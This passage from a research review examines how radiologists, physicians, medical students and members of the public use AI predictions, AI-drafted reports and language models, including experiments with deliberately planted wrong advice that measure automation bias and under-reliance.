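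The method also assumes that the probabilities a radiologist entered capture everything in her reading that overlaps with the AI's. Nobody can check this directly, and if she noticed something that the AI also detected but it affected none of the numbers she entered, the calculated overlap is wrong. The model also uses one pair of weights for all radiologists, although separate estimates for each radiologist vary considerably. The researchers pre-registered the experiment's main outcomes but not this part of the analysis.

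### Caution and the fear of being sued

Radiologists might also be reluctant to rule disease out, and so lower their estimates less readily than they raise them. The model does not test for this, because it uses the same b in both directions. Always reporting the higher of their own probability and the AI's could explain why middling predictions raised estimates. However, radiologists did not always do this, since they lowered their estimates on average when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

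Fear of a lawsuit is one possible reason for such caution. The participants faced no legal risk because they were reading old cases, but they may have brought habits from work.

Experiments on liability have mostly measured how other people judge the doctor. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), 2,000 US adults considered a physician less liable for harm if the physician had accepted the AI's advice, even when the advice departed from standard care. More than 1,300 people took part in a study described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), and they blamed radiologists more for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it. Mock jurors were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rates, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. *How Following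 Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) extends this research to legal systems in which court-appointed experts decide.

If doctors understood these attitudes and acted on them, they would agree with the AI more often, especially when it flagged a possible disease. This tendency to agree could help explain why middling predictions raised radiologists' estimates, but it is the opposite of automation neglect.

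Doctors may see the legal risk differently. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) interviewed ten physicians, and all ten worried that relying on an AI without thinking critically could count as negligence. In the theoretical model in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), physicians use the AI too little at intermediate levels of liability, because they mainly want to protect themselves. At high levels they use it too much, because liability also gives the AI company a stronger incentive to make its product accurate.

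None of this work measures whether the fear of being sued changes how radiologists use AI predictions. Testing that would require an experiment that varies the legal risk and records the diagnoses. Liability is a plausible influence but has little direct evidence so far.

### Knowing how good you are

In an interview, Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Alex Moehring, a co-author of the experiment, attributes the radiologists' weak response almost entirely to neglect of the AI. He contrasts them with a group of fact-checkers, whose main error was overconfidence. Overconfidence would have been a more obvious explanation for the radiologists too, since someone who overrates her own judgement should give it too much weight, which would make d larger than 1.

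A d of 0.88 fits that view, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because d stays at 1 if a radiologist is overconfident in her unaided estimate and equally overconfident with the AI. The version with adjusted estimates is more informative, and its d of 0.64 shows no sign of overconfidence either.

Confidence may still affect who gains more from AI. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 people online to look at 160 photographs and estimate the chance that each person was over 21. They randomly chose 493 participants to see an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The AI, a predictive model published in 2018, outperformed about 94% of people working alone. Participants learned that it was better than the average person but worse than the best, and that its probabilities were calibrated.

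The researchers had people judge photographs without AI advice and measured their ability, beliefs and calibration. Ability is how often a person is right. Beliefs are the probabilities the person reports, which also show how confident they are. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches ability, so a person who is 80% confident on average but right 65% of the time is miscalibrated by 15 percentage points.

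AI advice raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%, but 68% of the people who received it did worse than they would have by copying the AI. People who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 1.4 points more at the same level of ability, and people who were one standard deviation more able gained 2.2 points less at the same level of calibration. Someone with low ability who knew it could therefore expect to gain nearly 10 points, while someone with high ability and poor calibration could expect to gain less than 3.

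Overconfident people seem to benefit less from AI advice mainly because they reject good advice. When the AI was right, seeing its estimate raised accuracy by 13.6 points, but by 2.5 points less for each standard deviation of extra confidence. When the AI was wrong, seeing its estimate lowered accuracy by 17.4 points. The loss seemed larger for less confident people, but the difference was too uncertain to be sure. People working without advice correctly judged 70% of the photographs that the AI got right, but only 53% of those it got wrong. People and the AI therefore tended to make mistakes on the same faces, so their agreement was weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would have been if their errors were independent.

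About 80% of the age-guessing participants were overconfident, and the average overconfidence across all of them was 10.6 points. AI advice still helped them considerably, so poor calibration can't by itself explain why the radiologists gained nothing. However, the age-guessing participants also had a simpler task and more room to improve.

Caplin and colleagues also simulated perfect calibration for everyone. AI advice had reduced the gap in predicted accuracy between the 75th and 25th percentiles from 5.8 points to 3.9, and in the simulation it shrank to 2.3. The simulation assumes that people who became better calibrated would gain as much as people who already were. The researchers randomised AI advice but not calibration, so they cannot test this assumption. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), researchers did intervene on people's self-confidence, and those participants more often sided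 with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI.

Martin, who also worked on the age-guessing study, estimates that among radiologists of similar accuracy, those who are better calibrated gain more from AI, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation of calibration. Agarwal and colleagues cite this as evidence that better-calibrated radiologists gain more, but calibration on its own had no association with the gain (p = 0.96). This is probably because well-calibrated radiologists also tended to be more accurate to begin with, and accurate radiologists had less to gain. A hospital that gave its AI to the best-calibrated radiologists without considering their accuracy could therefore expect no extra benefit.

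## What do readers of medical images do when the AI is wrong?

Doctors who read medical images often accept an AI's mistakes, including some they would have avoided without the AI. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately give doctors wrong advice, usually far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

### Planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which runs from a normal breast to a very probable cancer and guides decisions about biopsy. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed an AI had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

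| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Average over 40 mammograms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column averages the other two, weighted by the number of right (28) and wrong (12) suggestions. A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%, and only the very experienced group did that well. The others accepted most of the wrong suggestions and rejected about a fifth of the right ones.

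Dratsch and colleagues call this automation bias, which in medicine means accepting automated output uncritically. But every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show which mistakes the radiologists would have made without one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the radiologists were responding to a supposed AI rather than a product in use.

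Doctors seem to accept wrong advice about as readily from a person as from an AI. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis, to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. The suggested diagnosis was wrong in two cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought an AI had produced it, a sign of algorithm aversion, but the stated source made no detectable difference to their diagnoses.

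About 28% of the radiologists accepted both pieces of wrong advice and another 28% rejected both. Among the other physicians, 42% accepted both and 17% rejected both. Two cases per doctor are too few to tell whether some doctors are gullible and others critical. If every radiologist had an even chance of accepting each piece of wrong advice, a quarter would accept both and a quarter would reject both, which is close to what happened. Gaube and colleagues also counted any disagreement with wrong advice as a correct diagnosis, whatever the doctor proposed instead, so true accuracy may have been lower than reported.

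### Do explanations help?

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) also measured how well clinicians did without AI. In 2022 and early 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read vignettes and chest X-rays of patients whose breathing had failed, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a standard predictive model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

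Accuracy was 73.0% without AI. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. At those rates, an AI would lower accuracy overall if it behaved like the biased model in more than about one case in five and like the standard model in the rest.

Half the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted areas of the X-ray. These should have exposed the bias, since some pointed to features irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. With explanations, the biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points. That drop was 2.3 points smaller than without explanations, a difference too uncertain to distinguish from zero, though the margin of error allows a benefit of up to 7 points.

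Explanations also added little when the AI was useful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% with explanations added, but the increase from adding explanations was not statistically significant.

### Missed disease and false alarms

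Recent experiments with commercial products still find that AI errors mislead clinicians, though clinicians may have become warier of AI since 2023. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 mammograms without AI, then again with it six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader caught 71% of these cancers without the AI and 39% with it.

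The set also included 14 healthy patients for whom the AI had raised a false alarm. Readers correctly cleared 21% of these patients without the AI and 39% with it. The software marked any area scoring at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion, so some of the false alarms had low scores, which may have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy patient whose marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged her mammogram without the AI, but only two did with it.

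Eye-tracking suggested that readers searched less carefully when the AI had missed a cancer. Taib and colleagues, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), attribute the missed cancers to reduced search effort. However, the readers' eyes settled on a spot 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, a small change compared with the large drop in cancers detected. Some readers may have seen the cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. Making the software more sensitive would reduce its misses but add marks, and cases with four or more marks took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for those with none.

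Experience may protect readers better against false alarms, because they can check the spot the AI has marked. In Kim, Schramm and colleagues' *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery, on 20 brain scans. Commercial software had raised a false alarm on ten of the scans. Without the AI, the three least experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings that the falsely marked spot was healthy. With it, they were certain in only 7. The three most experienced radiologists were certain in 19 readings both with and without the AI.

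With the same software, the inexperienced radiologists found 100% of the real aneurysms, up from 69%. But Kim and colleagues had chosen the scans for the software's correct findings and false alarms, so the experiment was not designed to show what happens when it misses something. Two radiologists also said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI's finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. Their comments give some direct support to the idea that liability makes radiologists reluctant to dismiss a warning.

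Training made a similar difference in Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues' *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026). Twenty radiology residents read fictional descriptions of breast images with estimates of cancer risk, both generated by GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model. Early-stage residents made correct management decisions 77.3% of the time when the estimate was right, but only 45.3% when it was wrong. Advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. The residents were given the findings and only had to interpret them, so this was an easier test than spotting a cancer that the AI had overlooked.

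People who change their minds after seeing AI advice have not always deferred to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some residents changed a rating because the AI's advice made them notice something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When residents changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason was trust in the AI.

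### How an underweighted AI can still mislead

These results may seem to conflict with automation neglect, the finding that radiologists gave the AI's evidence less weight than their own. But a small weight can be enough to change a decision. Suppose a patient has an abnormality that a radiologist, reading alone, considers 40% likely. The AI misses it and gives a score that is 20 times as common in healthy patients as in sick ones. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, her new log-odds are

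0.26 × log(1/20) + 0.88 × log(40/60) = −1.14

or a probability of about 24%. If she had treated the score as independent evidence and given it full weight, she would have gone down to 3%. But 24% is already below the threshold of about one third at which the typical radiologist in that experiment recommended treatment or follow-up, so she sends the patient home.

The AI's largest errors misled the radiologists in that experiment, but they were too rare to affect the average much. Dratsch and colleagues made wrong suggestions common and asked readers to choose a category, which leaves less room for partial adjustment than a slider does. A low average weight on the AI's advice may also come from a reader who ignores most suggestions but adopts a few completely, including wrong ones.

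The same AI can therefore help on average and do harm when it is wrong. Pesapane notes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a week after publishing the study by Taib and colleagues, the same journal published one in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists.

### When the AI writes the report

Generative AI can draft the radiologist's report. A radiologist who sees a probability such as "30%" still has to decide what to write, but a draft already states conclusions, and she accepts any that she leaves unchanged. If the draft omits a finding, she has no sentence to question. Fluent, confident text might also make automation bias more likely, though the studies covered by *Augmentation or erosion?* did not test this directly.

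In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) had one qualified radiologist and two residents report on 20 chest CT scans, starting from either a standard template or a draft. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the findings in the original reports, and the researchers used it to add one to three errors to half of them. The median time per report was 573 seconds with the template and 435 seconds with a draft. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report when readers started from a draft, compared with 0.38 when they started from the template.

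This is encouraging but very limited evidence. The averages amount to 8 errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29, too few to rule out a substantial increase in errors. Acosta and colleagues also found no significant difference for the drafts with planted errors, but did not report how many of those errors remained in the final reports. The platform highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, which made invented findings easier to spot than omitted ones. One reader's average time rose from 947 to 1,015 seconds. Four of the seven authors worked for a radiology AI company.

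Real drafts can also save time. In a 2025 experiment by Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues, five radiologists took 34.2 seconds per chest X-ray without drafts and 19.8 with them, according to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*. The drafts also made the radiologists' accuracy more alike. *Generative AI Model Significantly Reduces Chest X-Ray Reading Time* reports that the lowest sensitivity rose from 54.2% to 71.1%, while the highest stayed at about 81%. The highest specificity fell from 93.4% to 87.3%. One would expect this if all five relied on the same drafts, which would help the readers who missed the most and could hurt those who raised the fewest false alarms.

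Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence from live practice in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*. They studied a purpose-built model that drafted reports in a 12-hospital system between November 2023 and April 2024. Radiologists took 159.8 seconds per report with the drafts, 15.5% less than the 189.2 seconds for a matched set of their earlier reports. Colleagues without the model showed no such change over the same period. Reviewers rated 800 reports without knowing which had begun as AI drafts and found no difference in accuracy.

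Radiologists later corrected 17 of the 11,980 reports written with AI drafts and 16 of the 11,980 written without them. This is weak evidence about accuracy, because most errors probably never lead to a formal correction. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), reviewers found sentences with errors in 11.0% of the reports that radiologists wrote themselves. The drafting study's peer review is more informative than its count of corrections, but the study was not randomised and does not show what radiologists did when a draft was wrong.

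Huang and colleagues later studied CT scans, which take longer to report. The study covered 52,230 scans, with AI-assisted readings from January to April 2025, according to *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (Carey, 2025). AI drafts saved an estimated 5.7 minutes per report, and the rate of later corrections again did not change.

Some of the time saved in such studies may come from having a template to fill in. In an experiment described in EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Chest Radiograph Reporting*, eight trainees and medical students took 88.1 seconds to write a report in their own words, 37.3 seconds to complete a template, and 25.0 seconds when predictive AI had already filled it in. The template therefore accounted for about four fifths of the saving. Accuracy improved only with the AI, although six of the eight readers said they didn't trust it much. They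 always used the AI last, so practice may have contributed.

### What unedited acceptance shows

In a second study, *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, Hong and colleagues (2025) tracked five radiologists as they read 756 chest X-rays in seven batches. The share of AI drafts they accepted unchanged rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, while reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds.

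The acceptance rate alone is not enough to tell whether the radiologists were becoming careless. Suppose that 60 of 100 drafts need no changes. One radiologist accepts exactly those 60. Another accepts 45 of them, needlessly rewords the other 15, and accepts 15 drafts that contain errors. Both accept 60% of the drafts, but only the first relies on them appropriately. The rate may have risen because the radiologists checked less, or because they stopped making cosmetic changes once they were used to the AI's style.

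The 60% figure is not suspiciously high compared with how often radiologists accept each other's reports. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* cites a large study in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. However, reviewers may accept a report that still needs changes. In ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026), AI reports were about as acceptable as radiologists' reports but more likely to need revision.

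The breakdown by type of X-ray is more concerning. Radiologists accepted 68.9% of drafts for normal X-rays and 52.6% for abnormal ones, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. They were right to be more careful with abnormal X-rays, but we can't tell whether 52.6% was too many without knowing how many of those drafts were correct.

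Radiologists can edit an AI draft heavily without checking it carefully. In the live study by Huang and colleagues, the median chest X-ray draft needed word changes equal to 31% of its length to match the final report, and the median draft for other body parts needed 63%. A radiologist who makes that many changes can still leave out a nodule that the AI missed. To measure reliance, researchers would have to compare how readers handle drafts with and without known errors, as Acosta and colleagues did, but with far more than three readers.

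## Do doctors and patients reach better diagnoses with a language model?

In most randomised trials, doctors have diagnosed written cases more accurately with a large language model than without one, though usually less accurately than the model did alone. But in a British trial with 1,298 members of the public, those who consulted a language model were worse at naming the likely illness than those who used a search engine or whatever else they would normally use.

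### GPT-4 and 50 physicians

The best-known trial found almost no benefit from giving doctors a language model. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All of them could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half could also use ChatGPT with GPT-4, one of the strongest models at the time. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

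For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each. They then named the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps, such as tests. Graders who didn't know which physicians had used GPT-4 gave one point for each plausible diagnosis, up to two for the findings that supported it and up to two for the findings against it. A correct final diagnosis earned two points, compared with up to 12 for the findings across all three diagnoses.

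The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The margin of error for the difference runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. Goh and colleagues planned the trial to detect a difference of 8 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The odds of a correct final diagnosis were 1.4 times as high in the GPT-4 group, but that estimate is also too uncertain to rule out harm.

GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Goh and colleagues estimate that it beat the physicians without AI by 16 points, but this is much weaker evidence than the comparison between the two groups of physicians. GPT-4 gave only 18 answers, three for each of the six cases, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 to 30 points. The analysis was also exploratory, and the researchers made several secondary comparisons without correcting for the chance that one of them would show a difference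 by luck.

The researchers also probably wrote better prompts for GPT-4 than the physicians did. They refined their prompt over several attempts, following published advice, and entered it with the full text of each case. The physicians received no training in prompting. Of the 25 in the GPT-4 group, nine had used a language model at most once before, and only three used one every week. GPT-4 scored 92% with skilled users who gave it the whole case, so the advice the physicians saw may have been worse.

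The grading may also have favoured GPT-4, because a language model will fill in every box of a form with evidence for and against each diagnosis. A physician with ten minutes per case might know the diagnosis and still lose points for writing too little.

The trial's scores can't show whether the physicians asked poor questions or rejected good answers. Overconfidence might lead physicians to reject good answers, but *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, an October 2026 review, notes that the trial did not identify overconfidence as the cause.

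### Treatment decisions

GPT-4 helped more in a second trial, which mainly tested decisions about patients' care. The right plan for a suspicious lump in the lung, for example, depends partly on whether the patient is likely to return for a follow-up appointment. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh's group gave 92 physicians five case descriptions that revealed information in stages, as a real case would. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, compared with 35.7% for those without it. The estimated gain was 6.5 points. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case.

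Some of the gain may reflect longer answers. The graders gave credit for correct statements and deducted nothing for wrong ones, and each extra 100 characters was associated with about 0.3 more points. Among answers of similar length, the gain from GPT-4 was 3.7 points. That figure is probably too low, since some of the extra text will have been good ideas that the physicians got from GPT-4. In a separate check, 7.7% of the responses written with GPT-4 could have led to severe harm, compared with 7.5% of those written without it.

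GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it.

The two trials don't establish that language models help with treatment but not with diagnosis. The second trial also included some questions about diagnosis, and on those the physicians with GPT-4 did 12.1 points better, nearly twice the overall gain of 6.5 points. The trials' main results don't clearly conflict either, since a 6.5-point gain is within the first trial's margin of error.

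### Trials with newer models

The gain was far larger in Pakistan, where Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with 58 physicians. Their trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and scored answers much as Goh's diagnostic trial did. Physicians scored 71.4% with GPT-4o and 42.6% with only conventional resources. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points more than the physicians who used it, although they beat it in 31% of cases. According to LUMS, Qazi's university in Lahore, these cases involved warning signs and context that the AI seemed to miss.

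In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 doctors, three quarters of them kidney specialists, up to ten difficult cases each. Doctors could list three diagnoses per case and were counted as right if one of them was correct. Doctors without AI were right 37.2% of the time. The other doctors answered once, saw a suggestion that GPT-5, a 2025 model, had produced in advance, and could then revise their answer. Their final answers were right 57.5% of the time, while GPT-5 alone was right in 77.1% of cases.

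The doctors with AI were right 25.4% of the time before they saw its suggestions, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI. They may have put less effort into a first answer that they knew they could change. The 20-point difference between the groups is therefore a fairer measure of the benefit than the 32-point improvement within the AI group.

Medical students in Germany did better with GPT-4o than either did alone, a rare case of complementarity. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, gave 68 students three cases of joint and immune disease. Students who used GPT-4o put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without it and 71.6% for GPT-4o alone. The lead over GPT-4o alone was only six answers out of 102. The size of the benefit also depends heavily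 on one case, an inflammation of the blood vessels, which 85% of the GPT-4o group and none of the control group diagnosed correctly.

| Participants and task | Model | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 US physicians, diagnosis | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| 92 physicians, mainly treatment | GPT-4 | 36% | 43% | 44% |
| 58 physicians in Pakistan, diagnosis | GPT-4o | 43% | 71% | about 83% |
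| 68 German medical students, rheumatology | GPT-4o | 32% | 78% | 72% |
| 97 doctors, nephrology | GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The first three rows show scores on a grading scheme and the last two show the share of cases diagnosed correctly, so the gains are only roughly comparable.

MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a newer language model that European regulators have cleared for medical use. Doctors who used it were faster but no more accurate.

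### Why the results differ

Chance probably explains part of the difference. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found an average gain of 0.2 standard deviations. When Goh and colleagues planned their first trial, they expected scores to have a standard deviation of about 16 points, which would make the average gain about 3 points. A trial of 50 physicians would usually fail to detect an effect that small, so the scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it are about what we would expect if GPT-4 gave a typical benefit.

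Gains of 20 points or more are too large to be due to chance. Better prompting is a plausible reason for the German result. Roemer and colleagues gave the students a standard prompt, told them to enter the complete case, and made them try again if they left anything out. GPT-4o therefore received all the information the students had, and poor prompts didn't reduce its advantage.

But prompting is not the only obstacle, because the kidney doctors made limited use of GPT-5 even though they didn't have to write a prompt. In 178 answers, the doctor was initially wrong and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong, an under-reliance rate of 52%. Bentegeac and colleagues connect this with interviews in which physicians described filtering AI output through their own reasoning. That habit is sensible, but it works badly when the doctor's reasoning is wrong.

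Bentegeac and colleagues also point to Qazi's trial as evidence that training helps. All of Qazi's participants had completed 20 hours of training on how to use language models and on their limitations. But the physicians without AI had the same training, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the 27.5-point adjusted gain was due to it. Physicians without the training might have gained nearly as much from AI.

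The physicians in Pakistan also had more room to improve. Without AI, they scored 42.6%, while those in Goh's diagnostic trial scored 74% on a similar scale. Another trial, *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, gave GPT-4o to physicians in three countries. Performance rose by 18% in Kenya, 10.7% in Indonesia and 7.2% in the Netherlands, which narrowed the gap between Kenyan and Dutch physicians. Starting performance may matter as much as training, though no trial in the table varied either at random.

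Goh's two trials both used GPT-4, so model strength can't explain why their results differed. A stronger model gives doctors more to gain, as GPT-5 did in nephrology, but they benefit only if they recognise when it is right. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the trials that also scored the AI alone and found that doctors with AI did not consistently beat it.

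### When the advice is wrong

Qazi and colleagues also tested how trained physicians respond to bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six vignettes in the summer of 2025. All had completed the 20-hour course, which included practice in evaluating AI output critically. Each vignette came with a GPT-4o recommendation that they could consult or ignore. Half the physicians received the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. According to the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were meant to be subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor.

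According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations. Physicians offered the original advice scored 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those offered the altered advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. They also ranked the correct diagnosis first more often, in 90.5% of cases compared with 76.1%.

The 14 points are an average over all six vignettes, and half of those contained no planted error. If the two groups did equally well on the unaltered ones, the errors cost about 28 points on each vignette that had one. That is a large loss for physicians who had just learned to look for such mistakes, and who didn't have to use the AI at all. (Qazi and colleagues have since tried adding a warning, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.)

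Like the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. Suppose half of physicians would diagnose a case correctly on their own and 90% would with good advice. Even if bad advice influenced no one, accuracy would be 40 points lower with bad advice than with good. Some of the 14-point difference in the trial may therefore come from physicians lacking good advice rather than from the errors misleading them.

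Qazi's earlier trial gives a rough idea of how these physicians might have done without AI. Participants in that trial scored 42.6% with conventional resources, while the physicians who received the altered advice scored 73.3%. The earlier trial had different participants and possibly harder cases, so the scores are not properly comparable. But physicians may still have done better with GPT-4o than they would have without it, even when it was wrong half the time.

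In a reply to the trial by Qazi and colleagues, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. This is a fair objection to the label "automation bias", because the trial did not test whether physicians would have resisted the same errors in a textbook or from a colleague. The chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues supports the objection, since the stated source of the advice made no detectable difference there. The objection matters less for a hospital about to give all its doctors a chatbot, because even if the chatbot's errors are no more misleading than a colleague's, they can do more damage if doctors consult the chatbot more often.

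*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a trial in Spain that included the comparison Qazi's lacked. Thirteen family doctors talked to simulated patients while an assistant based on GPT-4o listened and suggested diagnoses. The doctors could see the suggestions in roughly half of the consultations. In the rest, the assistant still produced suggestions, but the doctors couldn't see them and had no other reference material.

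When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not. So in most cases where doctors seemed to accept bad advice, they and the assistant had made the same mistake independently. The 17-point difference is consistent with over-reliance, but it was not statistically significant. Overall, the assistant improved the doctors' accuracy. Their list of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The company that makes the assistant helped produce the study.

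Roemer's trial contains a clearer example of people being misled, because the students wrote down an answer before they saw the AI's. One case described a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. Of the 34 students in the GPT-4o group, 25 diagnosed it correctly on their own. GPT-4o usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which by definition begins before the age of 16, although the woman's symptoms had started only four months earlier. After seeing its suggestions, only 18 students had the right answer, and the number who chose the juvenile disease rose from 1 to 13. Two students asked GPT-4o about the age limit and kept their correct diagnosis.

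Across all three cases, Roemer and colleagues count 8 instances of over-reliance among the 29 times GPT-4o was wrong, and 8 of under-reliance among the 73 times it was right. But 28 of the 29 wrong suggestions concerned the woman with arthritis, so the over-reliance figure is weak evidence about other kinds of mistake. Before the students used GPT-4o, the more confident ones were more often right, but afterwards their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

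The kidney doctors seem to have been much harder to mislead. Only 1 of their 69 initially correct answers became wrong after GPT-5 gave a wrong suggestion. But the 69 appear to include answers on which GPT-5 agreed with the doctor, leaving no bad advice to resist, so the true rate of over-reliance could be higher. Still, these doctors missed far more correct answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

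### Members of the public

Patients have to decide which symptoms to mention, and they usually know too little medicine to judge the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people manage this. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 people in the UK read everyday medical scenarios and imagined having the symptoms. They named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

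The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenarios. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high for participants without a language model as for those with one.

The conversations went wrong in two places, which the transcripts make it possible to separate.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
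| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The drop from the first column to the second arose during the conversation, often because participants left out important details. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that in 16 of them the first message left out necessary information. In seven of those, participants added symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which did little to prompt the model to suggest other causes.

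The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

An even larger loss occurred between the models' suggestions and the participants' final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations, but only about a third of participants included one in their final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were relevant, which is little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

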